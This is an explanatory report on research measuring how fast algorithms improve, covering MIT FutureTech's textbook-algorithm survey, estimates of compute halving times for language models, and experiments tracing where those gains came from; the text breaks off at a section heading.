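# MIT FutureTech's research on how fast algorithms improve, including language models

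## What algorithmic progress means, and the record of textbook algorithms

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach the same result. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order, and two algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in how many steps they take. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies how fast algorithms improve, along with other trends that drive computing and AI. Neil Thompson founded the group in 2019 and directs it. It has over 110 researchers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Neil Thompson*.

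A better algorithm can be compared with a faster chip because both make a computation finish sooner, the algorithm by needing fewer operations and the chip by carrying out more of them per second. Replacing a method that takes a million operations with one that takes half a million saves as much time as doubling the chip's speed.

Research on AI models measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer,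 which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates the tokens of a passage directly to one another, and most current language models use it.

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If one design reaches a certain loss with 10²¹ FLOP and an improved design reaches it with a quarter of that, the gain is 4. Researchers often express the pace of these gains as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for fixed performance to fall by half. A halving time of *h* months is equivalent to a gain of 2^(12/*h*) per year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was roughly eight months, which gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year.

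### From single cases to a catalogue

For a long time, the evidence for fast algorithmic progress came from a few favourite cases. The best known concerns linear solvers, programs that find the best plan (for a factory, say) under linear constraints. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of Sherry and Thompson's later survey, quotes Martin Grötschel's account of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speed-up, faster processors supplied a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited this case to support a much broader claim that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had.

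Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at more fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She collected records from Boolean satisfiability logic puzzles, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small increments that formed a fairly smooth curve.

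Grace also warned about selection bias, because people write about the problems that improved fastest. In her own material, solvers' performance in satisfiability competitions rose by 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Retrospective surveys, whose authors chose their test problems after the fact, showed significantly faster progress on the same kind of task. The linear-solver example may have the same bias, since it became famous because the improvement was so large.

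Yash Sherry, a visiting student at MIT, and Thompson tried to get round the difficulty by letting textbook writers choose the problems. For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), they used the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science programmes to list 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases, robotics, and a combined subfield of statistics and machine learning. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. They then traced the history of each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. They ended up with 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 members. To keep out classroom exercises, they included a family only if at least one research paper directly addressed its problem.

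### How the survey turns discoveries into yearly rates

In this catalogue, a discovery counts as an improvement only if it achieves a lower worst-case asymptotic time complexity. Time complexity describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. Suppose that sorting *n* file names takes 0.5(*n*² + *n*) steps. For large *n*, the squared term is much larger than the linear one, so theorists drop the linear term and the constant factor and write O(*n*²). "Worst-case" means that the figure holds even for the input of a given size that takes the most steps. Sherry and Thompson chose this measure because it requires no assumption about which inputs are typical, and because papers on new algorithms report it more often than any other.

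By this rule, the average family had about eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first one. The maximum subarray problem (finding which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum) shows how the rule works. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution that took on the order of *n*³ steps, and soon reduced that to *n*². Michael Shamos reached *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes on the order of *n* steps. David Gries published another such method later that year. The catalogue includes Kadane's method but not Gries's, which was no faster in this sense.

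To convert a step from one algorithm to another into a speed, Sherry and Thompson fix a problem size, divide the old number of operations by the new one, and spread the ratio over the *t* years in question:

yearly improvement = (old operations ÷ new operations)^(1/*t*) − 1

If an algorithm family improves from *n*² to *n* log₂ *n* operations over 40 years, its yearly rate of improvement depends on the problem size *n*. At *n* = 1,000, the old method needs 1,000,000 operations and the new one about 10,000. That is a 100-fold improvement, or about 12% a year compounded over the 40 years. At *n* = 1 million, the improvement is about 50,000-fold, or about 31% a year.

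Hardware progress is measured here with SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. Sherry and Thompson's draft reports a gain of about 50,000-fold over those 39 years, or roughly 32% a year. In the worked example, the discovery therefore lags far behind hardware progress with a thousand data points and roughly matches it with a million.

The survey also counts only years from 1940 onward, so that a method from ancient Greece does not pull its family's average improvement rate towards zero. It records no improvement when a family moved from one exponential algorithm to another. Going from 2^(2*n*) steps to 2^*n* greatly reduces the number of steps, but at *n* = 1 billion no computer could finish either calculation.

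### What the survey found

Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates for 110 of the 113 families. In the other three, the formulas for the early and late algorithms were too different to compare. The last column of the table adds the worked example.

| Problem size (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family, per year | From *n*² to *n* log *n* over 40 years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
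| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 54% |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for problem sizes above about 1.06 trillion. So the broad claim of 2010 was wrong for most algorithms at most sizes, though it holds for a substantial minority, which grows with problem size.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These large gains came mostly from replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one, whose step count grows only as a fixed power of *n*. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock, which is trivial with one dial, tedious with four and hopeless with fifty. About 31% of families began with exponential algorithms. One such family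 constructs the best possible binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items. Its algorithms were exponential until 1971, when Donald Knuth found one that takes *n*³ steps and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes *n* log *n*.

Percentages mean little when an algorithm improves from exponential to polynomial time. At *n* = 1,000, a move from 2^*n* to *n*³ is an improvement by a factor of about 10²⁹², or some 20 million times every year for forty years. In practice, this means only that a problem that was impractical to solve became practical. A few such cases would almost entirely determine an average across the 110 families, so the medians and shares are the figures to use.

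Algorithms also improved in rare, large steps, whereas chips improved smoothly. Between 1977 and 1982, the number of operations needed to solve the maximum subarray problem for a list of a million numbers fell by a factor of a trillion, and the problem's complexity has not improved since. Spread over forty years, that gain is equivalent to efficiency doubling every year, but it all came within those five years. Across the whole catalogue, a family with an *n*³ algorithm had an average 1.55% chance per year of improving to *n*².

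This result is compatible with Grace's smooth curves because the two studies measured different things. Grace mostly tracked the performance of working programs, where many small engineering improvements add up. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in complexity, which are jumps by definition. A chess program that gets slightly better every year through tuning would appear only in Grace's data.

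These shares count each family once, no matter how much computing the world does with it. The finding that 43% of families improved faster than hardware at a billion data points therefore doesn't show what fraction of actual computing bills fell that fast.

### Does the measure track real savings?

Asymptotic complexity ignores constant factors. A new algorithm might take on the order of *n* steps instead of *n*², but with a constant so large that nobody would ever run it. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 for multiplying matrices, and its successors, have no known implementations for this reason. If new algorithms often had such large constants, the survey would overstate progress throughout.

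Sherry and Thompson tested for it by counting steps with the constants left in. Only 11% of the papers gave such counts, so they reconstructed the rest where they could from pseudocode, the informal program outlines that authors publish. Counting Sort, for instance, has a complexity of O(*n*), but its pseudocode contains four loops over the data, so it takes 4*n* steps. In the 65% of families where they obtained counts for both the first and last algorithms, the improvement was nearly identical with and without constants. They could not check the remaining 35%, and they concede that complicated algorithms may be both harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

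A result of November 2026 shows a different weakness, at the small end of the scale. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, found a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this "a huge open problem for decades". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, 6.2 Astra, and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

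How much computation it saves depends on the previous best bound, and Chekuri (2024) gives the history in *Topics in Graph Algorithms*. For a network with *m* links and *n* points, Borůvka's method, the oldest, takes on the order of *m* log *n* steps. Andrew Yao cut this to *m* log log *n* in 1975, and others reduced it further until Bernard Chazelle reached *m* α(*m*,*n*) in 2000. Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows very slowly. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that it does not exceed 4 for any network that could physically exist. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had already found a linear-time method in 1995, but it relies on random choices.

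By Sherry and Thompson's formula, the new algorithm improves on Chazelle's by at most a factor of 4. Over 26 years, that is between 5 and 6% a year, while chips at their historical pace improved by the same factor in about five years. The gain would disappear if the new method needed four times as many operations per link. All the work from Borůvka onwards adds up to a factor of about 20 for a network of a million points. The 2026 result settled a question about the limits of computation, but it makes almost no difference on a measure of saved operations.

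### A slowdown, and what the catalogue leaves out

The kinds of discoveries that the survey counts became rarer after the 1970s, when researchers created 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known. Sherry and Thompson offer several explanations without choosing among them. Some families may already have optimal algorithms, the easy discoveries may be gone, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

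There is decent evidence for the first of these. For some problems, mathematicians can prove a lower bound, a number of steps that no algorithm can get below. In comparison sorting, for example, merge sort reached the limit of *n* log *n* in the 1940s, so no later method can have a better worst-case complexity. In an MIT master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) compiled such bounds for the families in the survey and found that a few problems still have large gaps between the best algorithm and the proven limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), which summarizes several follow-up studies, reports that around half of problems have asymptotically optimal algorithms. A family may therefore have stopped improving because it has reached its limit. The survey's data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether AI systems that produce new algorithms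 will reverse the decline in families that can still improve.

The survey also deliberately excludes parallel algorithms, because they spread the same total work over many processors rather than reducing it. Quantum algorithms and reductions in memory use are excluded too. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, about 80% of problems have seen minimal improvement in memory use, so the survey probably missed little there. Leaving out parallel algorithms matters more, because over half of the problems in another follow-up dataset have at least one, and on modern hardware they can greatly reduce the time a user waits.

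Sherry and Thompson's catalogue leaves out approximate algorithms, which is its most important omission for AI. It includes only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct or optimal answer to a precisely defined problem. Training a neural network meets neither condition, because there is no mathematical definition of the right continuation of an arbitrary text and no practical training procedure guarantees the best possible parameters. The catalogue would therefore not record a switch from LSTMs to transformers, however much computation it saved. The hardware benchmark, SPECInt, also suits AI poorly because it measures general-purpose processors, while developers train large models on graphics chips and other specialised hardware. Sherry and Thompson do suggest that better algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are large. But they infer this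 from the way gains grow with *n* in textbook problems, and none of their 110 rates comes from a trained model.

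## The estimate from published language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of progress in trained models, using image recognition. They trained newer designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The most efficient design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given a factor of 11 over the same years.

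Retraining old and new designs side by side gives a clean comparison, but only at the chosen level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the measured pace of progress could differ by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so progress looks slow. It may never reach a hard target however much compute it gets, so progress looks almost infinitely fast. They therefore fitted one equation to many published image classifiers, with terms for compute, data and year of publication. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

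Tamay Besiroglu belonged to both MIT FutureTech and Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In March 2024 the two groups, led by Epoch, posted *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that applied the same approach to text. The revised version presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same title but different numbers.

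### The models and their scores

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the publication date, parameter count, training dataset size and test score needed for the analysis. They tested 25 models themselves and took the other scores from the papers.

The scores come from three standard text collections. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of newspaper text. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

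The main analysis uses at most three models from each paper, so that a few large papers don't dominate. It also leaves out models that look up text in a database or learn from the outputs of a larger model, because their performance probably depends on size and data in a different way.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to several hundred transformer training runs:

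L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited parameters and data because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

This law has no place for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues add one by supposing that progress makes each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. If *t* is the number of years since some reference date, then

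effective parameters = N · e^(g_N · t)

effective data = D · e^(g_D · t)

where g_N and g_D are constant yearly growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · t)

with α_year = α · g_N and β_year = β · g_D. A computer can now search for the values that best reproduce the 231 models' losses. Dividing the year coefficients by the exponents gives back the growth rates: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β.

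Training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. It doubles when e^((g_N + g_D) · t) equals 2, and therefore

halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

In the preprint's fit for parameters, α_year is 0.004 and α is 0.068, so g_N is about 0.06. For data, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so g_D is 0.90. g_N and g_D sum to 0.96 per year, and 0.693/0.96 is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

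By these numbers, nearly all the progress came from better use of data and hardly any from better use of parameters. But Anson Ho wrote in 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters, while the total for compute was much more stable.

The equation above is one of about 90 variants that the team compared by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant has separate values of *A* and *B* for each text collection, a single rate of progress for all three, and no irreducible loss (*E* = 0). It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models.

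### Two versions of the result

| Version and method | Median halving time | Interval | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred model | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Preprint, ten best models | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9 times (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS, preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9 times (2.1 to 12) |
| NeurIPS, all model forms | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (see below) | 3.0 times (1.4 to 133) |

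The often-quoted range of "5 to 14 months" comes from the preprint and became widely known partly through Epoch AI's summary. The range covers only the uncertainty within the preferred equation. Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors. They also changed how they pooled the equations to make the pooled range better reflect doubt about which equation is right.

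The NeurIPS paper gives the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval in the main text but as a 90% interval in the abstract. The abstract is probably correct, because a footnote comparing the new results with the preprint's 95% intervals gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast end of the range.

Some technical choices also change the central estimate considerably. If *D* counts every token a model processes, including repeats, the median halving time drops from 6.1 to 3.0 months. The researchers reasonably prefer to use the size of the dataset, because some papers report going over the same text hundreds of times, with diminishing returns. They also measured directly how much compute later models used to match two particular older ones, and got longer halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, though each comparison rests on a handful of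 models. A halving time of around eight months is a reasonable middle value, but the data fit a year or more nearly as well.

### The 22,000-fold gain

The paper estimates that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure compounds the pooled rate, at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 7.5 months. Nine years, or 108 months, contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

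The halving time is in the exponent, so modest changes to it change the gain enormously. At 11.3 months, the slow end of the preferred model's interval, the gain is about 750-fold. At 6.1 months it is over 200,000-fold, and at 3.3 months it is an absurd 7 billion-fold or so.

Ho and colleagues say they never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. They could hardly have done so, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute used in 2023. They also warn that some innovations save more compute at large scale than at small scale, an effect that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) later made central to their account in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. So the figure doesn't mean that a developer in 2023 could have matched a 2014 model with 1/22,000 of its training compute.

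### Compute, algorithms and the transformer

Physical training compute grew even faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that it rose roughly a million-fold over the same nine years, based on a doubling every six months, though that rate strictly gives about 260,000-fold. Multiplying a million by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of that rise.

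They also divided up the credit for the improvement in the models' predictions. Each change's share depends on the order of the changes, because a better algorithm may add more to a large model than to a small one. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order. By this method, 60 to 95% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models came from larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% from algorithms. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu had given algorithms a larger share, between 25 and 70%.

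The share due to algorithms was highest in the early years. In the NeurIPS version, it is about 44% between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 5% between a transformer of 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. It is more likely that the share fell because spending on compute rose sharply than because algorithmic research slowed down. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change at the start of 2018, they estimated that it was slightly faster afterwards.

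"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" measures the transformer's contribution with a constant factor that multiplies the predicted loss of the 103 transformers in its dataset. The factor lowers the loss by only 5.4%, but loss falls so slowly with scale that matching even a small reduction takes much more compute. In the paper's fit, doubling the compute cuts loss by about 3.4%. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the paper estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate. The preprint's estimate was 7.2.

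This comparison is between the transformer and the average of all the other designs in the data. On one translation test, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent system, so the gain varies with the task and with what the transformer replaces.

### What the data cannot separate

Newer language models tend to be larger. If every 2020 model had been ten times the size of every 2018 model, it would be impossible to work out how much of the improvement came from size and how much from two years of better algorithms. The estimate is possible only because models from the same year vary in size. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between size and year among the reasons for their wide intervals.

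In this equation, better training text has the same effect as a better algorithm, because both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. In one experiment the researchers cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a fixed-size model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change alone had the effect of three to four years of progress. They expect the problem to affect only a few models in the dataset, since about 85% had trained on the benchmark's own training text. Refitting the equation to only those models gave a similar halving time of 5.7 months.

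Papers also differ in how they run the tests. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the design. Giving models more of the preceding text also helps, and a rough calculation suggests that this reduced losses 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If researchers gradually adopted more favourable test conditions, the estimate is too high, though Ho and colleagues doubt that this could explain a 10% improvement every year.

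Finally, the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. Post-training can greatly improve performance on practical tasks such as programming, so a halving time for loss may be a poor guide to progress in what models can do.

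### Whitfill's objection

A more basic problem is that the equation assumes every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is implausible and can bias the result. Developers run small experiments to learn how good their algorithms are, then decide how much compute and data to use. Their choices may therefore depend on the quality of their algorithms, which the dataset does not record.

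He shows the effect in a simplified version with unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss. Let ε stand for how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the trend for the year. Taking logarithms, the true relation is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year · t − β · ε

but Ho and colleagues fit the equation without the last term. Suppose that developers with better algorithms also use more data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the advantage to data, so β comes out too high. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so it comes out too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the rate comes out too high.

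Either case is plausible. A company that is good at gathering data may also be good at designing algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead can release the leading model without a huge dataset, and may see no reason to pay for one.

Whitfill compares exponents for a hint about the direction. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas the preprint's value is 0.04. Dividing the same β_year by an exponent nine times as large would make progress nine times slower. The factor applies to the growth rate, so a halving time of 7.5 months would become more than five and a half years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold.

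The value of 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data from a published chart and refitted the law. Hoffmann's own fit, which a technical error had stopped too early, gave 0.285. With that value the factor would be about seven, and with the NeurIPS version's β of 0.030 it would be about twelve.

Whitfill also ran a simulation that kept the real dataset sizes and dates but used artificial losses, generated with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. He then varied the correlation between data and algorithm quality. The method's estimate was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers. He calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for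 many other reasons.

Ho and colleagues had already offered one such reason in the preprint. About 80% of their models with known compute fall between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes, so the exponents may be impossible to distinguish with their data.

The irreducible loss may matter more. The experimental law has an *E* of about 1.8, and its exponent of 0.37 describes only the loss above *E*. With unlimited parameters, that law predicts a total loss of about 2.28 for 10 billion tokens and 2.01 for 100 billion. An equation with *E* = 0, like the preferred one here, would need an exponent of only about 0.05 to pass through both points. Leaving out *E* would shrink β_year in much the same proportion as the exponent, so the ratio of the two, and therefore the halving time, would change far less than ninefold.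 Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss barely changed their exponents. But in that fit the irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was estimated at zero, so the fit did little to test the explanation.

The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence. The argument behind it is much stronger, and Ho accepts it. In his 2026 article for Epoch AI he writes that the assumption of equal algorithms across developers "is clearly false" and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He now gives the result as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. (Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, but fixing it changed little.)

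Ho still thinks that the true rate is severalfold a year, mainly because different methods support this. One of the estimates he lists comes from Whitfill's own paper with Snodin and Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which estimated about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these estimates also rely on models whose developers chose the compute. Whitfill's main suggestion for avoiding the bias is to run experiments in which researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

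## Experiments on where the gains came from

Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and five colleagues trained small models with old and new methods to test whether the known innovations could add up to the statistical estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. They reported the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they posted in November 2025 and revised a year later.

### Removing one improvement at a time

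An ablation removes one component from a system to measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its older counterpart. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters) for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. This loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so the models were very weak.

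| Newer component | Older component | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm normalisation | Layernorm normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

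Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The optimiser is the rule for updating the network's parameters. Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to its intermediate results.

Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. Including the switch from an LSTM raises the predicted gain to 21.7 times, but the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

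They attribute this to old parts fitting badly into a new design. A Model T engine in a modern car might run worse than it did in the Model T, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a factor of about 6 for the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer. These numbers come from lines fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

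For innovations they did not test, the team took rough estimates of the gains from other papers: a factor of at most 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even if these gains and the tested ones multiply fully, the total is about 76, and the statistical estimate is nearly 300 times larger.

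### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations measured gains at a single, tiny scale. In a scaling experiment, researchers train the same design at many sizes to see how quickly its loss falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this for transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and for LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, all on web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute *C*:

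L − 1.9 = a / C^γ

Setting the losses of an old and a new design equal and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

gain = k · C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

where *C* is the new design's compute and *k* is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design's exponent is a third larger, the gain grows as the cube root of compute, so it slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase.

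The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a lower target loss, but the retro transformer scaled almost like the modern one. The switch to transformers was therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. The later refinements helped by nearly the same factor throughout the range tested.

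A single old innovation of this kind can look like continuing progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then increase only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale in that time, a method that assumes equal gains at every scale would give an estimate of about 39% algorithmic progress a year.

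Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility. Three of the equations they tried allowed for different kinds of scaling exponents, including some that change over time, and these predicted the left-out models nearly as well as the preferred equation did. They could not tell from their data whether the gains came from a steady stream of new ideas or from a few that help more at larger scales.

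### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens.

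Hoffmann's team repeated the analysis in 2022 and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to his small models and to parameters he had left out of the count.

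Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is true and calculated how much more compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with Kaplan's rule as with Hoffmann's. Kaplan's rule increases the amount of data slowly, so the loss from too little data also shrinks slowly and eventually dominates. The two rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan studied but diverge at larger ones. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the gain is a factor of 3.7, within the range of 2 to 4 that Ho and colleagues' preprint gave for the largest models of its time. The calculation assumes that developers really followed Kaplan's rule before 2022.

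### Rebuilding the total

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold figure, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023 according to a trend line. Three factors make up the total:

- 352 for the switch from the LSTM to a retro transformer trained by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for the switch to Chinchilla's rule
- 2.6 for everything else, which is roughly the measured 1.33 for later refinements times 2 for mixture-of-experts.

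Together, the factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold. Because they multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The first two account for ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360), or 88% of the total.

The first version of the paper had higher numbers, which many discussions still quote. It gave a 6,930-fold gain for 2023, a figure that also appears in the abstract listed by the ICML 2026 conference. At the larger compute of 2025, it gave a 21,400-fold gain, with 91% from the two scale-dependent changes.

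The revised total of 3,360-fold is a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000, but the periods do not quite match. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues computed it for 2014 to 2023. A halving time of eight months over eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, making the shortfall much larger. Extrapolating to 10²⁵ FLOP, which Ho and colleagues took as the scale of the largest models, would raise the 3,360 considerably and narrow the gap. The difference in speed is modest, since a 3,360-fold gain means a halving time of about 9 months over nine years or 11 months over eleven, compared with eight.

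The paper also credits Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold gain from the transformer. The number seems to be Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold result for translation, which Ho and colleagues quoted alongside their own much lower estimates. Hernandez and Brown divided the recurrent system's 4 × 10¹⁹ training FLOP by a fifth of the transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, because the transformer had caught up by that point in its training. They found only a 9-fold gain over a stronger Google translation system that came out a year before the transformer.

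### The choice of reference algorithm

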